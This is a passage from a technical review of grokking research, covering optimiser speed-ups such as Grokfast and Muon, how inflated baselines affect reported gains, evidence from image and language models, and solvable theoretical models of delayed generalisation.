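They tested this on a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy. They tried 28 combinations of k and w, and the best took 2,940 steps, a 13.6-fold speed-up. Starting the filter at step 500, after the network had fitted its training data, reduced this to 1,920 steps. Using only the average gradient did not work, so the quickly changing part of the gradient was also necessary.

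The headline 50-fold speedup comes from adding a weight decay of 0.01 to the filter, which cut the time to about 790 steps. Lee and colleagues compared this with the same baseline of 39,890 steps, which apparently had no weight decay. When they tried the baseline with a decay of 0.01, training became unstable. They therefore chose the decay that suited the filter, without looking for one that suited ordinary training. With w = 100, each step also took 2.4 times as long, so the speedup in running time was about 20-fold. A later version keeps a running average instead and needs much less memory.

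Zhou and colleagues reran both versions with a weight decay of 0.001 for every method. They used half the table for each task and counted the steps to 95% test accuracy.

| Task, modulo 97 | Ordinary training | Grokfast, last w gradients | Grokfast, running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 |
| a − b | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 |
| a × b | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| a² − b | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 |

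In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Grokfast's largest speedup was about threefold, and on addition both versions were slightly slower than ordinary training. On multiplication, the task behind the 50-fold claim, the best speedup was about 1.1-fold. Grokfast may have been at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues kept its original filter settings and were promoting a competing method, NeuralGrok. NeuralGrok trains a small extra network to reweight the gradients, and it was 1.4 to 3 times faster than ordinary training.

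Grokfast did better on a harder task, combining five numbers modulo 7. It reached 95% accuracy in 8,853 steps, whereas ordinary training had failed after a million steps. But ordinary training also succeeded once Zhou and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, so learning the task did not require a filter for slow gradients.

### Equalising the directions of an update

Muon and a related method called egalitarian gradient descent make an update equally strong in all its directions. The gradient for a layer is a matrix G, which one can write as a sum of separate directions:

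G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each s measures how strong the gradient is in one direction. If s₁ is 100 and s₂ is 1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second. Orthogonalisation replaces every s with 1, so learning no longer lags in the directions where the gradient is weak. Muon applies a fast approximation of orthogonalisation to its running sum of gradients, while egalitarian gradient descent orthogonalises the current gradient.

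Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even). Averaged over all tasks and three versions of softmax, the time to reach 95% held-out accuracy was 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon. They used several seeds but do not say how many. They gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay and do not report searching for a good value. They report the time to generalise but not the delay after memorising, which may have been short for addition because they trained on 80% of the table.

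Wang gives a more detailed comparison on addition, with four seeds per learning rate. The entries are the mean number of steps to first reach 95% held-out accuracy.

| Learning rate | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 seeds) | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 |

Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at the middle learning rate and no faster at the highest. Raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 saved far more steps than switching to Muon.

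The result also depended on the operation. On multiplication, Muon needed 1,850 steps and AdamW 2,250. On subtraction, Muon needed 8,925 and failed with one seed of five, while AdamW needed 5,850 and never failed. Wang attributes the subtraction result to an extra factor by which Muon scales its updates, and writes that the versions without this factor beat AdamW. In the reported figures, only the version with rougher orthogonalisation did so, needing 5,040 steps, while the version with standard orthogonalisation needed 6,230.

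The rougher version reached 95% accuracy on addition in 1,395 steps, ahead of Muon's 1,750, but its accuracy later collapsed in six of eight seeds. Wang therefore also measured the step after which accuracy stayed at or above 95% until training ended. By that measure, the rougher version took 3,800 steps and Muon still took 1,750.

This stricter measure depends on run length, because longer training gives accuracy more time to dip. At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon's stable time was 1,856 steps in one of Wang's experiments and 4,744 in another, probably because the second trained for longer. Muon did better than AdamW on this measure in both experiments, so its advantage in stability is better supported than its advantage in speed.

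In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) report much larger gains. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on half the addition table and counted epochs to 95% accuracy. Column normalisation, an alternative to their method that takes less computation, only rescales each column of the gradient matrix to length 1.

| Modulus | SGD | Egalitarian gradient descent | Column normalisation |
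|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 863 |
| 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 328 |
| 127 | 3,293 | 62 | 133 |

The speed-up is 45- to 53-fold in epochs but 11- to 14-fold in computing time, because orthogonalisation makes each epoch slower. All methods used a learning rate of 0.7 and a weight decay of 0.0001. If SGD had no momentum, the timescale of weight decay (one divided by the product of these two values) was about 14,000 steps. The SGD runs took roughly four times that long at every modulus, so weight decay probably determined how long they took. Stronger decay might have made SGD much faster.

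Egalitarian gradient descent took only about 1,000 steps at modulus 97, too few for weight decay to shrink the weights by more than about a tenth, so it must have reached a good solution in another way. Equalising the directions may help, but so may the length of the steps, because orthogonalised updates, unlike ordinary ones, do not become tiny once the network fits its training data. Column normalisation also prevents tiny steps but does not equalise the directions, and it was 12 to 25 times as fast as SGD.

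### How the baselines differ

Four studies tested transformers on multiplication modulo 97, so their baselines are easy to compare. Times are measured in steps to about 95% held-out accuracy.

| Study | Ordinary training | Alternative | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 39,890 | Grokfast with weight decay: 790 | 50 |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | 55,780 | Grokfast: 910 | 61 |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | 55,780 | Approximate egalitarian gradient descent: 980 | 57 |
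| Zhou and colleagues | 1,280 | Grokfast: 1,150 | 1.1 |
| Wang | 2,250 | Muon: 1,850 | 1.2 |

The alternatives all took between 790 and 1,850 steps, while the baselines took between 1,280 and 55,780. Wang used one layer and 40% of the table, and the others used two layers, but most of the difference in speed-up comes from how slow the baselines were. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob took their settings from the Grokfast paper, so their slow baseline does not independently support the larger speed-ups.

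The same problem affects a test on MNIST digits. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob found that AdamW needed 43,100 steps to reach 85% accuracy, Grokfast 1,800 and egalitarian gradient descent 700. But they used the setup from *Omnigrok*, where standard starting weights remove the delay without a new optimiser.

None of these studies reports a thorough search for the baseline's best weight decay. Zhou and colleagues tried only two values, and Wang varied the learning rate but reported no sweep of weight decay. Prieto and colleagues' orthogonal gradient method beat the best weight decay they tried, so a change of optimiser can shorten the delay more than tuning weight decay does. But the 50-fold figures greatly overstate the gain over a well-tuned baseline.

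## Observations in image and language models

In ordinary training on images and text, held-out accuracy usually rises along with training accuracy. Most reported delays on such data either come from setups designed to produce them, such as training on MNIST with enlarged initial weights, or concern something other than held-out accuracy.

### Why the four features are hard to define for text

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. It typically sees each passage about once, so it has no small training set on which its accuracy reaches 100%. Its loss on a passage can level off before it has seen that passage, because it has learned from similar ones.

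Held-out text shares many words, phrases and facts with the training text, so it is unclear which test examples are new. The training fraction also has no direct equivalent for text, because nobody can list every possible sentence.

Some researchers use the word "grokking" more loosely. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They say that "grokking" begins when a dataset fills this capacity, after which models memorise less and start to generalise. Their evidence comes from comparing models trained on datasets of different sizes, so it is relevant to the claim about data but does not involve a delay during training.

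### Delays during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delays in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining). They took 10,000 training passages from each of four subjects (maths, code, common sense and chemistry) and compared the model's loss on them with its accuracy on test questions in the same subject.

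They counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint at which, then and ever after,

loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ.

Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject, so that 20% to 25% of the passages counted as memorised before the last checkpoint. They counted a test question as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, with at most one mistake. Because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, they lightly fine-tuned each one before testing it.

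The study found that the model memorised different passages at different times, with no single delay for the whole model. Its test scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised many passages. Maths and code required more memorised passages than the other two subjects.

Li and colleagues therefore looked for "local" grokking, a delay within a group of related examples. They grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it learned them, then paired the groups whose texts were most similar. In the four maths pairs they plot, accuracy rose after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

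This is a much looser phenomenon than grokking on an addition table. In the robustness checks on chemistry, a passage could count as memorised with a loss of 1.5 to 2.0, meaning that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of only 14% to 22%. A loss that settles at this level shows that the model has stopped improving on the passage, but it hardly shows that the model has memorised it.

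The grouping also produces the sharp rises in the plots. A question the model had answered correctly one checkpoint earlier would belong to an earlier group. The model must therefore get every question in a group wrong at the checkpoint just before the group's date, and nearly always right afterwards. Each group's accuracy would jump even if accuracy over all questions rose smoothly.

The length of the delay also depends on how passages are paired with questions, and a passage worded like a question may not have taught the model to answer it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* adds that, because of fine-tuning, the timing may not reflect pretraining alone.

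The evidence for continued change inside the model is better. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily used experts in each layer until they accounted for 70% of the routing weight. They then calculated two measures:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into another's. Changing 3,1,5 into 3,1,7 takes one substitution.
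- **Pathway consistency** is how similar the router's choices are from one layer to the next, based on the vectors the router uses to represent the experts.

After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the passages' pathways through the model became more alike and more consistent between layers. Distances between maths and code passages showed no such trend, so this was not just a general drift in routing. A second model, with 55 million parameters, behaved similarly. Like Nanda and colleagues' transformer, both models kept changing while the loss curve was flat.

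Li and colleagues propose these measures as a substitute for a test set because the measures' correlations with test accuracy were at least 0.92 in absolute value in every subject. But they included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with only four to six checkpoints. With so few checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. A better test would be whether the measures can identify a model whose accuracy has stalled.

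### A held-out split for grammar

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* comes closer to the original definition by building a held-out set. It trains models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, then tests whether they prefer sentences like "Paula references Robert" to "Paula reference Robert". A pair counts as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, such as "Paula references", appears word for word in the training text.

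On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs. Randomly reassigning the pairs to two groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a long lag.

These five patterns came from a collection of 67. The study dropped most of the others because the model learned them too early or never learned them well enough, or because they could not be tested with a short phrase. Six remained, and one of those showed no lag with any of its three seeds. The filtering makes sense for studying a delay, but the result provides little evidence about how common such delays are.

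Word frequency could also explain the lag. Phrases found in the training text probably contain a larger share of common words, which a model tends to learn first. Random reassignment does not rule this out, because it mixes common and rare words along with exposed and unexposed phrases. In addition, a phrase counts as exposed even if it first appears after the model has learned to judge it correctly.

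The model also had not fitted its training text by step 2,000, when its training loss was still 4.0, equivalent to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. The lag is therefore between learning easier and harder examples early in training, rather than between memorising and generalising, as in grokking.

The rise was also gradual. On one kind of subject-verb agreement, accuracy climbed from 51% at step 200 to 82% at step 600, with 57%, 64% and 70% at the checkpoints in between. Those 400 steps are about as long as the lag on the same pattern, which was 300 to 500 steps.

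### Late robustness instead of late accuracy

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make the broadest claim about image networks in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They measured robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. They made each example by repeatedly adjusting a test image's pixels in the direction that increased the network's loss, while limiting how much any pixel could change. They made new examples throughout training, so each set targeted the network in its current state.

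Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using standard starting weights and no weight decay. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps, well after the network had learned to classify ordinary test images. By step 200,000, it was almost as high as accuracy on ordinary test images. They call this *delayed robustness* and also saw it in other image networks and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

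Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on how the network divides up its possible inputs. A network with ReLU units acts as a linear function within each of many small regions, and units switch on or off at the boundaries between regions. The researchers estimated how many boundaries pass close to each data point. This number typically fell at first, rose while the network fitted its training data, and fell again as the boundaries moved towards the places where the network's answer changes. The second fall came before robustness improved. With fewer boundaries near an image, a small change to the image is less likely to alter the network's behaviour abruptly. The researchers do not know why the boundaries move so late.

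Rounding might account for some of the apparent robustness. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, and softmax collapse would leave it with no gradient to follow. But Humayun and colleagues also saw accuracy improve against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, so rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Counting delayed robustness as grokking widens the definition considerably. When test accuracy shows no delay, Humayun and colleagues ask whether a delay appears on some other set of examples. One can nearly always find examples that a network learns late if the choice is unrestricted. The claim that networks "always grok" is therefore much weaker than it sounds, since it can hold even when test accuracy shows no delay.

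Even delayed robustness depended on the setup. Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets that rescales signals using their average and spread across each batch. When they added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. A standard ResNet may therefore not show the effect within a normal training run.

The other features only partly match the arithmetic results. Robustness appeared sooner when the MNIST training set grew from 1,000 to 60,000 images, but the experiment did not test for a minimum size. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose slowly, taking up to 190,000 steps after a wait of about 10,000. According to the paper's summary table, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 on MNIST delayed robustness, the opposite of its usual effect on modular addition. Elsewhere the paper describes weight decay as speeding up or slowing down the boundaries' movement,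 depending on its strength.

### Delays that researchers switched on

The clearest negative evidence comes from Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025). They say in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that delayed generalisation does not typically occur in ResNets on CIFAR-10, in transformers trained on ImageNet photographs, or in small pretrained language models fine-tuned on SST-5, which involves sorting film-review sentences into five grades. This fits the CIFAR-10 result from Humayun and colleagues, in which robustness was delayed but test accuracy was not.

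Han and colleagues could nevertheless create a delay by steering networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. They trained on

cross-entropy − λκ,

where κ is larger for sharper, less flat solutions. When they removed the extra term at epoch 200, a ResNet's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose sharply. With the term in place throughout training, accuracy ended at about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. The network had therefore generalised well above the 10% expected from guessing, even while the penalty held it back. Han and colleagues also applied standard regularisation after removing the term, which helped accuracy recover.

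From these experiments, they conclude that flatness is necessary for good generalisation. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) disputes this using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat solutions. On modular addition, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although their solutions were the flattest. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, 99% generalised.

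Flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but these results don't settle whether it is necessary. For a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, runs with weight decay scored about 9 on the kind of flatness measure Han and colleagues used, compared with 48 for runs without regularisation. Lower scores mean flatter solutions, so the networks that generalised were flatter by this measure, though scores varied widely between seeds. The same networks were sharper by another common measure of curvature.

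Harwani also reran image and text experiments from Han and colleagues and from *Omnigrok*. Adding SAM to weight decay shortened the time to reach the chosen accuracy, up to a point. That accuracy was low, at 60% on MNIST and 54% on film reviews, where guessing scores 50%. Harwani did not isolate the effect of weight decay on these tasks, so the results do not show whether weight decay caused the networks to generalise.

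Another 2026 study shows how an intervention can set the date of grokking. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, trained a plain network on addition modulo 113 and a small image network on MNIST. They wanted to know whether grokking changes a network's efficiency, which they define as

(training accuracy + test accuracy) / (2 × total energy used so far).

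Researchers tried to trigger grokking with a method they call Orthograd. Applying it at epochs 50, 100 and 150 did not produce grokking within 500 epochs. In runs of 20,000 epochs, they started it at a random point after epoch 5,000, and grokking followed 39 to 77 epochs later on average, depending on the network and the number format. In these longer runs, the delay from the start of training to grokking therefore depended mainly on when they started Orthograd.

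The intervention is unclear because Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher describe it both as adding large constants to the loss and as Prieto and colleagues' orthogonal gradient method. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its gradient, apart from rounding. They also write that softmax collapse triggers grokking, the opposite of what Prieto and colleagues found.

The data raise further doubts. The addition task used 100,000 pairs, but only 12,769 distinct pairs exist modulo 113. If the pairs were drawn at random, the 60% used for training would contain about 99% of all possible pairs, leaving almost no unseen pairs for testing. On MNIST, accuracy was only 30% to 50% between epochs 48 and 152, although a network of this kind normally exceeds 90% within a few epochs. The short runs may have shown no grokking simply because the networks had not yet fitted their training data.

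Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's formula implies that efficiency should rise during grokking, although they conclude that it keeps falling because so much energy has already gone into training. If test accuracy rises from near zero to 100% over 50 epochs around epoch 10,000, while training accuracy stays at 100%, the average of the two doubles. Total energy grows by only about 0.5%, so efficiency nearly doubles. If their curves show no such increase, either the rise in accuracy was small or the increase isn't visible at the scale of the plots.

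### What carries over from arithmetic

The table covers only the image and language experiments, apart from Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's, which also include addition.

| Study | Delay | Sharp rise | Amount of data | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Between loss levelling off and correct answers, in matched groups | Built into the grouping | Not tested | Not tested |
| *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* | 100 to 900 steps on five patterns, none on a sixth | Gradual in the example above | Not tested | Not tested |
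| Humayun and colleagues | In robustness | Gradual on CIFAR-10 | More data was faster; no test for a minimum | Weight decay had mixed effects |
| Han and colleagues | Not typical without the added penalty | Seen after removing the penalty | Not tested | A penalty against flatness delayed generalisation |
| Harwani | Studied in setups already known to show one | Not measured | Not tested | SAM was faster; weight decay not isolated |
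| Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher | None in short runs; triggered in long ones | Reported without a measure | Not tested | Weight decay not tested |

None of these studies establishes a minimum amount of data or shows that weight decay shortens a delay in test accuracy, so those two arithmetic results remain untested on natural data in ordinary training. More data improves robustness, which is consistent with the arithmetic results but concerns a different outcome.

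The arithmetic experiments suggest why ordinary training rarely shows a delay. A network that sees a few thousand equations for thousands of epochs can easily fit them before it learns the rule behind them, but it can hardly do the same with billions of words seen about once. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs is closer to the arithmetic setup and so more likely to show a delay, but the SST-5 experiments suggest that repeating a small dataset is not enough to produce one.

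## What solvable models predict

A delay between fitting the training data and generalising needs nothing more than two learning speeds. Take a linear model with two weights, each of which starts with an error of 1. The training inputs vary a lot in the first weight's direction and very little in the second's, with variances of 1 and 0.001. The test inputs have a variance of 1 in both directions. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, each error shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the training inputs in its direction, so the losses at time t are

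training loss = exp(−2t) + 0.001 × exp(−0.002t)

test loss = exp(−2t) + exp(−0.002t).

Training loss falls to 0.01 at about t = 2.4 and test loss at about t = 2,300. The second weight causes the gap because its error adds almost nothing to the training loss and, for the same reason, it receives almost no gradient. The model has no weight decay, learns no features and goes through no phase transition.

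The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.0001, training loss reaches it at about t = 1,150 and test loss at about t = 4,600. Test loss then takes four times as long as training loss, compared with a thousand times as long when the cutoff is 0.01.

Test accuracy rises gradually in this example. Suppose the test inputs follow a bell curve and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.2 of the true value. Test accuracy is then about 16% early on, 47% at t = 1,150 and 95% at t = 2,300. On a logarithmic time axis, this would still look like a plateau followed by a rise, because accuracy is only 17% at t = 100.

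### Linear models with barely enough data

Levi and colleagues solved a version of this problem with many learning speeds. A linear "student" with d inputs learns to copy a linear "teacher" from N random examples, using squared error. The examples are drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, but any finite sample varies less in some directions than in others. When d and N are large and d < N, the lowest variance in the sample is about (1 − √r)², where r = d/N. The student learns most slowly in the direction with the lowest variance, so learning in that direction becomes extremely slow as N falls towards d.

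Without weight decay, the delay between 95% accuracy on the training data and 95% on new data is approximately

delay = ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, this gives:

| Examples per input (N/d) | r | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 720 |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 56,000 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 10.5 million |

The formula assumes a very strict tolerance for counting a prediction as correct, and a looser one shortens the delay. If the squared error only has to be below 0.001, Levi and colleagues' equations for the losses give a delay of about 20,000 steps at r = 0.9, well under half the figure in the table. Larger starting weights have the same effect as a stricter tolerance, so they lengthen the delay in this model too, even though it has no features that could switch from lazy to rich training.

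The model needs at least as many training examples (N) as input dimensions (d) to generalize fully. With fewer, some directions do not vary in the training set, and without weight decay the test loss stalls at 1 − N/d of its starting value, however long training lasts. Weight decay would remove only about half of the remaining loss, because it shrinks the student's random starting weights in the unseen directions but cannot recover the teacher's weights there.

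### The edge of separability

In classification, the minimum number of training examples can be two per input instead of one. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies two groups of points with opposite labels. One input separates the groups cleanly, and the other d are noise. The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, here without weight decay.

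Beck and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the classifier eventually generalises perfectly if it has more than two training examples per noise input (N > 2d) and never does if it has fewer. With fewer, the noise alone is almost certain to separate the training labels, so the classifier can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights on the noise. With more, those weights level off, while the weight on the informative input keeps growing and eventually dominates.

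Just above the minimum, the noise weights grow very large before leveling off, and the informative weight takes extremely long to overtake them. In a simplified version with two data points, the ratio of the time to reach a low test loss to the time to reach the same training loss grows roughly as exp(½ ln²(1 − 2d/N)). This factor is 14 at d/N = 0.45 and about 40,000 at d/N = 0.495.

The boundary is exact only for infinitely large datasets. With 400 examples (N) and 190 noise inputs (d), the theorem behind the proof implies that noise can separate about 16% of random training sets, even though N is above 2d. Among runs with identical settings, most would then generalise late and some would never generalise perfectly. A grok-rate below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean that training was too short.

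How the delay looks depends on the optimiser. With gradient descent, test accuracy climbs from the start, and the delay is clear only if the noise is strong. With Adam, accuracy can stay at chance for a while before it rises, as in the original experiments. Beck and colleagues call this difference superficial and conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points like this one. But the difference matters for the claim of a sharp rise, because it appears even with the same model and the same kind of data.

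*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes while their settings are being tuned. Adding irrelevant inputs widened the gap between training and test accuracy. Both linear theories may explain this, since extra inputs raise d while N stays the same. By Levi and colleagues' formula, going from 500 to 900 inputs with 1,000 examples would lengthen the delay from 720 steps to 56,000.

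### Weights that only decay can remove

When a model has more weights than examples, weight decay can produce the delay by itself. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. In their simplest case, the correct answer is always zero and the weights start at random. The delay has the same cause that Kim identified in linear models. Part of the weights affects the outputs on new inputs but not on the training inputs, and only weight decay removes that part. The test error it causes takes about 2.3/(ηλ) steps to fall by a factor of 100, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

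The full theorem covers any target that the model's fixed features can express exactly, provided there are enough examples and features. Training error becomes small early, but test error stays above a chosen level long afterwards before it also becomes small. Weakening the weight decay enough can make this delay as long as desired. Xu and colleagues describe this as the first proof to cover all three stages. The theorem gives a lower limit on the delay but does not show that the improvement in test error is sharp.

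### A proof of a sharp change

The best theoretical support for sharpness comes from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They studied networks that can learn new features, under these assumptions:

- Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and the output changes smoothly with the weights. Smoothness rules out ReLU networks.
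- The starting weights are a fixed set of numbers multiplied by a large factor α, and the network's output starts at zero.
- Weight decay is positive but small, and it shrinks as a power of α.
- Training is continuous, as if the steps were infinitely small.
- The network could fit the training data using only its starting features.

Weight decay alone shrinks weights of size α to size 1 in time T = (ln α)/λ. Lyu and colleagues proved that the network's solution changes around this time. For any small positive c and large enough α, the network still behaves like a model with fixed features at time (1 − c)T. By (1 + c)T, it has come close to a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. With c = 0.01, the change takes about 2% of T, so it is sharp even on a linear time axis.

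The proof concerns the solution, not test accuracy. It establishes conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for the smallest weights, and Xu and colleagues object that it therefore does not prove grokking. Lyu and colleagues filled part of this gap with examples. In one, the correct label depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, and the network had 256 training examples. The early solution spreads its weights over many inputs and needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to generalise. The late solution concentrates them on a few inputs and needs on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. These estimates leave out constant factors, but 256 lies well between them, and the network grokked. The experiments on arithmetic also found a delay only in a middle range of training-set sizes.

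The late change can also make the network worse. When a network was trained on 32 examples from data that suited the early solution, its test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this *misgrokking*. Their theory predicts when the solution changes, but whether the change helps depends on the data.

They also report that a two-layer ReLU network learning modular addition still generalises perfectly without weight decay, but the rise in test accuracy is no longer sharp. Regularisation may therefore affect the shape of the rise as well as its timing.

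### A weak signal

A delay can also occur without weight decay and away from any critical amount of data. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, gave each example one informative input, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and d noise inputs. The model's weight on the informative input is the product of two trainable numbers, so it grows in proportion to its own size. The noise weights adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels by coincidence. The informative weight grows on a much longer timescale,

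ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/N)).

Take 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, which makes ℓ = 500. Let θ be the share of the correct answer that comes from the informative input. Without weight decay, θ/(1 − θ) grows as exp(t/ℓ), and it determines the test accuracy. The rise from 55% to 95% accuracy always takes about 1,300 units of time, but the wait before it depends on the starting value of θ:

| θ at the start | Time to 55% test accuracy | Time from 55% to 95% |
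|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 1,300 |
| 0.000001 | 6,400 | 1,300 |

The starting value of the informative weight therefore determines whether the rise is gradual or fairly sharp relative to the wait. A smaller starting value lengthens the delay in this model because training has to build up one small weight rather than get rid of large ones. In the experiments on digits and arithmetic, by contrast, larger starting weights lengthened the delay.

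Weight decay also delays generalization here, the opposite of its usual effect. With θ starting at 0.01, the theory predicts that a weight decay of 0.0001 increases the time to 95% accuracy by about a quarter. Above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95%, because decay stops the weak signal from building up the informative weight enough. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model from reaching 95%, as predicted.

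The model also needs a minimum amount of data to generalize. With fewer examples than noise inputs, it can fit every training label using noise alone, so training doesn't make the informative weight grow, and test accuracy ends at chance. Just above this minimum, the model can learn the informative input and still do badly on test data for a while because of its remaining noise weights. With 400 examples and 395 noise inputs, this adds about 2.2ℓ to the wait. But when the signal is weak enough, the delay occurs at any fixed ratio of noise inputs to examples below one. Being close to a critical point can therefore cause grokking but isn't required for it, contrary to the broadest reading of Beck and colleagues' conjecture.

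### A delay on selected test examples

The choice of test examples can also create a delay. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, trained a linear classifier without weight decay on two classes with a fixed gap between them. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary determine nearly all of the gradient. If one class has more of these examples than the other, the imbalance pushes the boundary away from its correct position.

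The boundary moves back toward the correct position, but very slowly. Its distance from that position is an offset divided by the size of the weights, and in the long run the weights grow only with the logarithm of time. Halving the distance then requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

Accuracy on ordinary test points was nearly perfect within about 100 epochs, but on test points very close to the boundary it fell to 50% and took 100,000 epochs or more to recover. Vedantam and colleagues say this is not grokking in its usual form. It resembles the delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues found in image networks.

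### Feature growth driven by leftover error

Pracher and colleagues derived a delay from feature learning itself, for two-layer networks trained with squared error and coupled weight decay. The derivation starts from the small error that decay leaves after the network has fitted its training data. For a pattern that the network can express with strength Λ, the share left unfitted is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ).

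With λ = 0.001, this is 0.2% for a strong pattern with Λ = 1 and 50% for a weak one with Λ = 0.002. The leftover error then changes the features, and Λ changes at the rate

2λ × [ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ],

where y is the size of the pattern in the target and a measures how strongly the error affects the features. When λ is small, it matters mainly through the factor in front, so doubling the decay roughly halves the wait. But Λ can only grow to √(λ² + ay) − λ, and this ceiling falls as decay gets stronger. When the ceiling is barely above the level needed to generalise, Λ takes very long to reach that level. Stronger decay therefore shortens the wait at first, then lengthens it, and finally prevents generalisation.

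The derivation assumes that a is positive and constant. It cannot explain grokking without weight decay, as in Gromov's network, because the growth rate is zero when λ is zero. In such a network, the error that drives feature learning would have to persist for some other reason.

Waiting times proportional to 1/(ηλ) are only weak evidence for this theory because, as Pracher and colleagues point out, Xu and colleagues and Kim showed that linear models with fixed features have the same timing. Better evidence comes from a network that Pracher and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. Periodic structure in its features strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

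Feature learning of this kind does not require a neural network. Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, which do not use gradient descent, as Xu and colleagues note. These machines alternate between fitting a model with fixed features and reweighting its inputs by how strongly the predictions respond to them. Gning and Dohmatob add that generalisation came with blocks in this weighting in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above.

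### The four features compared

Some form of delay follows in all seven solvable models, though from different causes. The other three features depend much more on the assumptions.

| Model | Long delay | Sharp rise | Minimum data | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | When examples barely outnumber inputs | No, the loss falls smoothly | One example per input | Not needed; can limit final accuracy |
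| Beck and colleagues | Just above the minimum amount of data | Depends on the optimiser | Two examples per noise input | Not needed |
| Xu and colleagues | When decay is weak | Not proved | Assumes enough examples | Removes leftover weights; weaker decay means a longer delay |
| Lyu and colleagues | With large starting weights and weak decay | Proved for the solution, not for test accuracy | Depends on the task | Sets the time of the change |
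| Gning and Dohmatob | When the signal is weak | Depends on the starting weights | More examples than noise inputs | Not needed; lengthens the delay or prevents success |
| Vedantam and colleagues | Only for test points near the boundary | No, recovery is slow | Not studied | Not needed |
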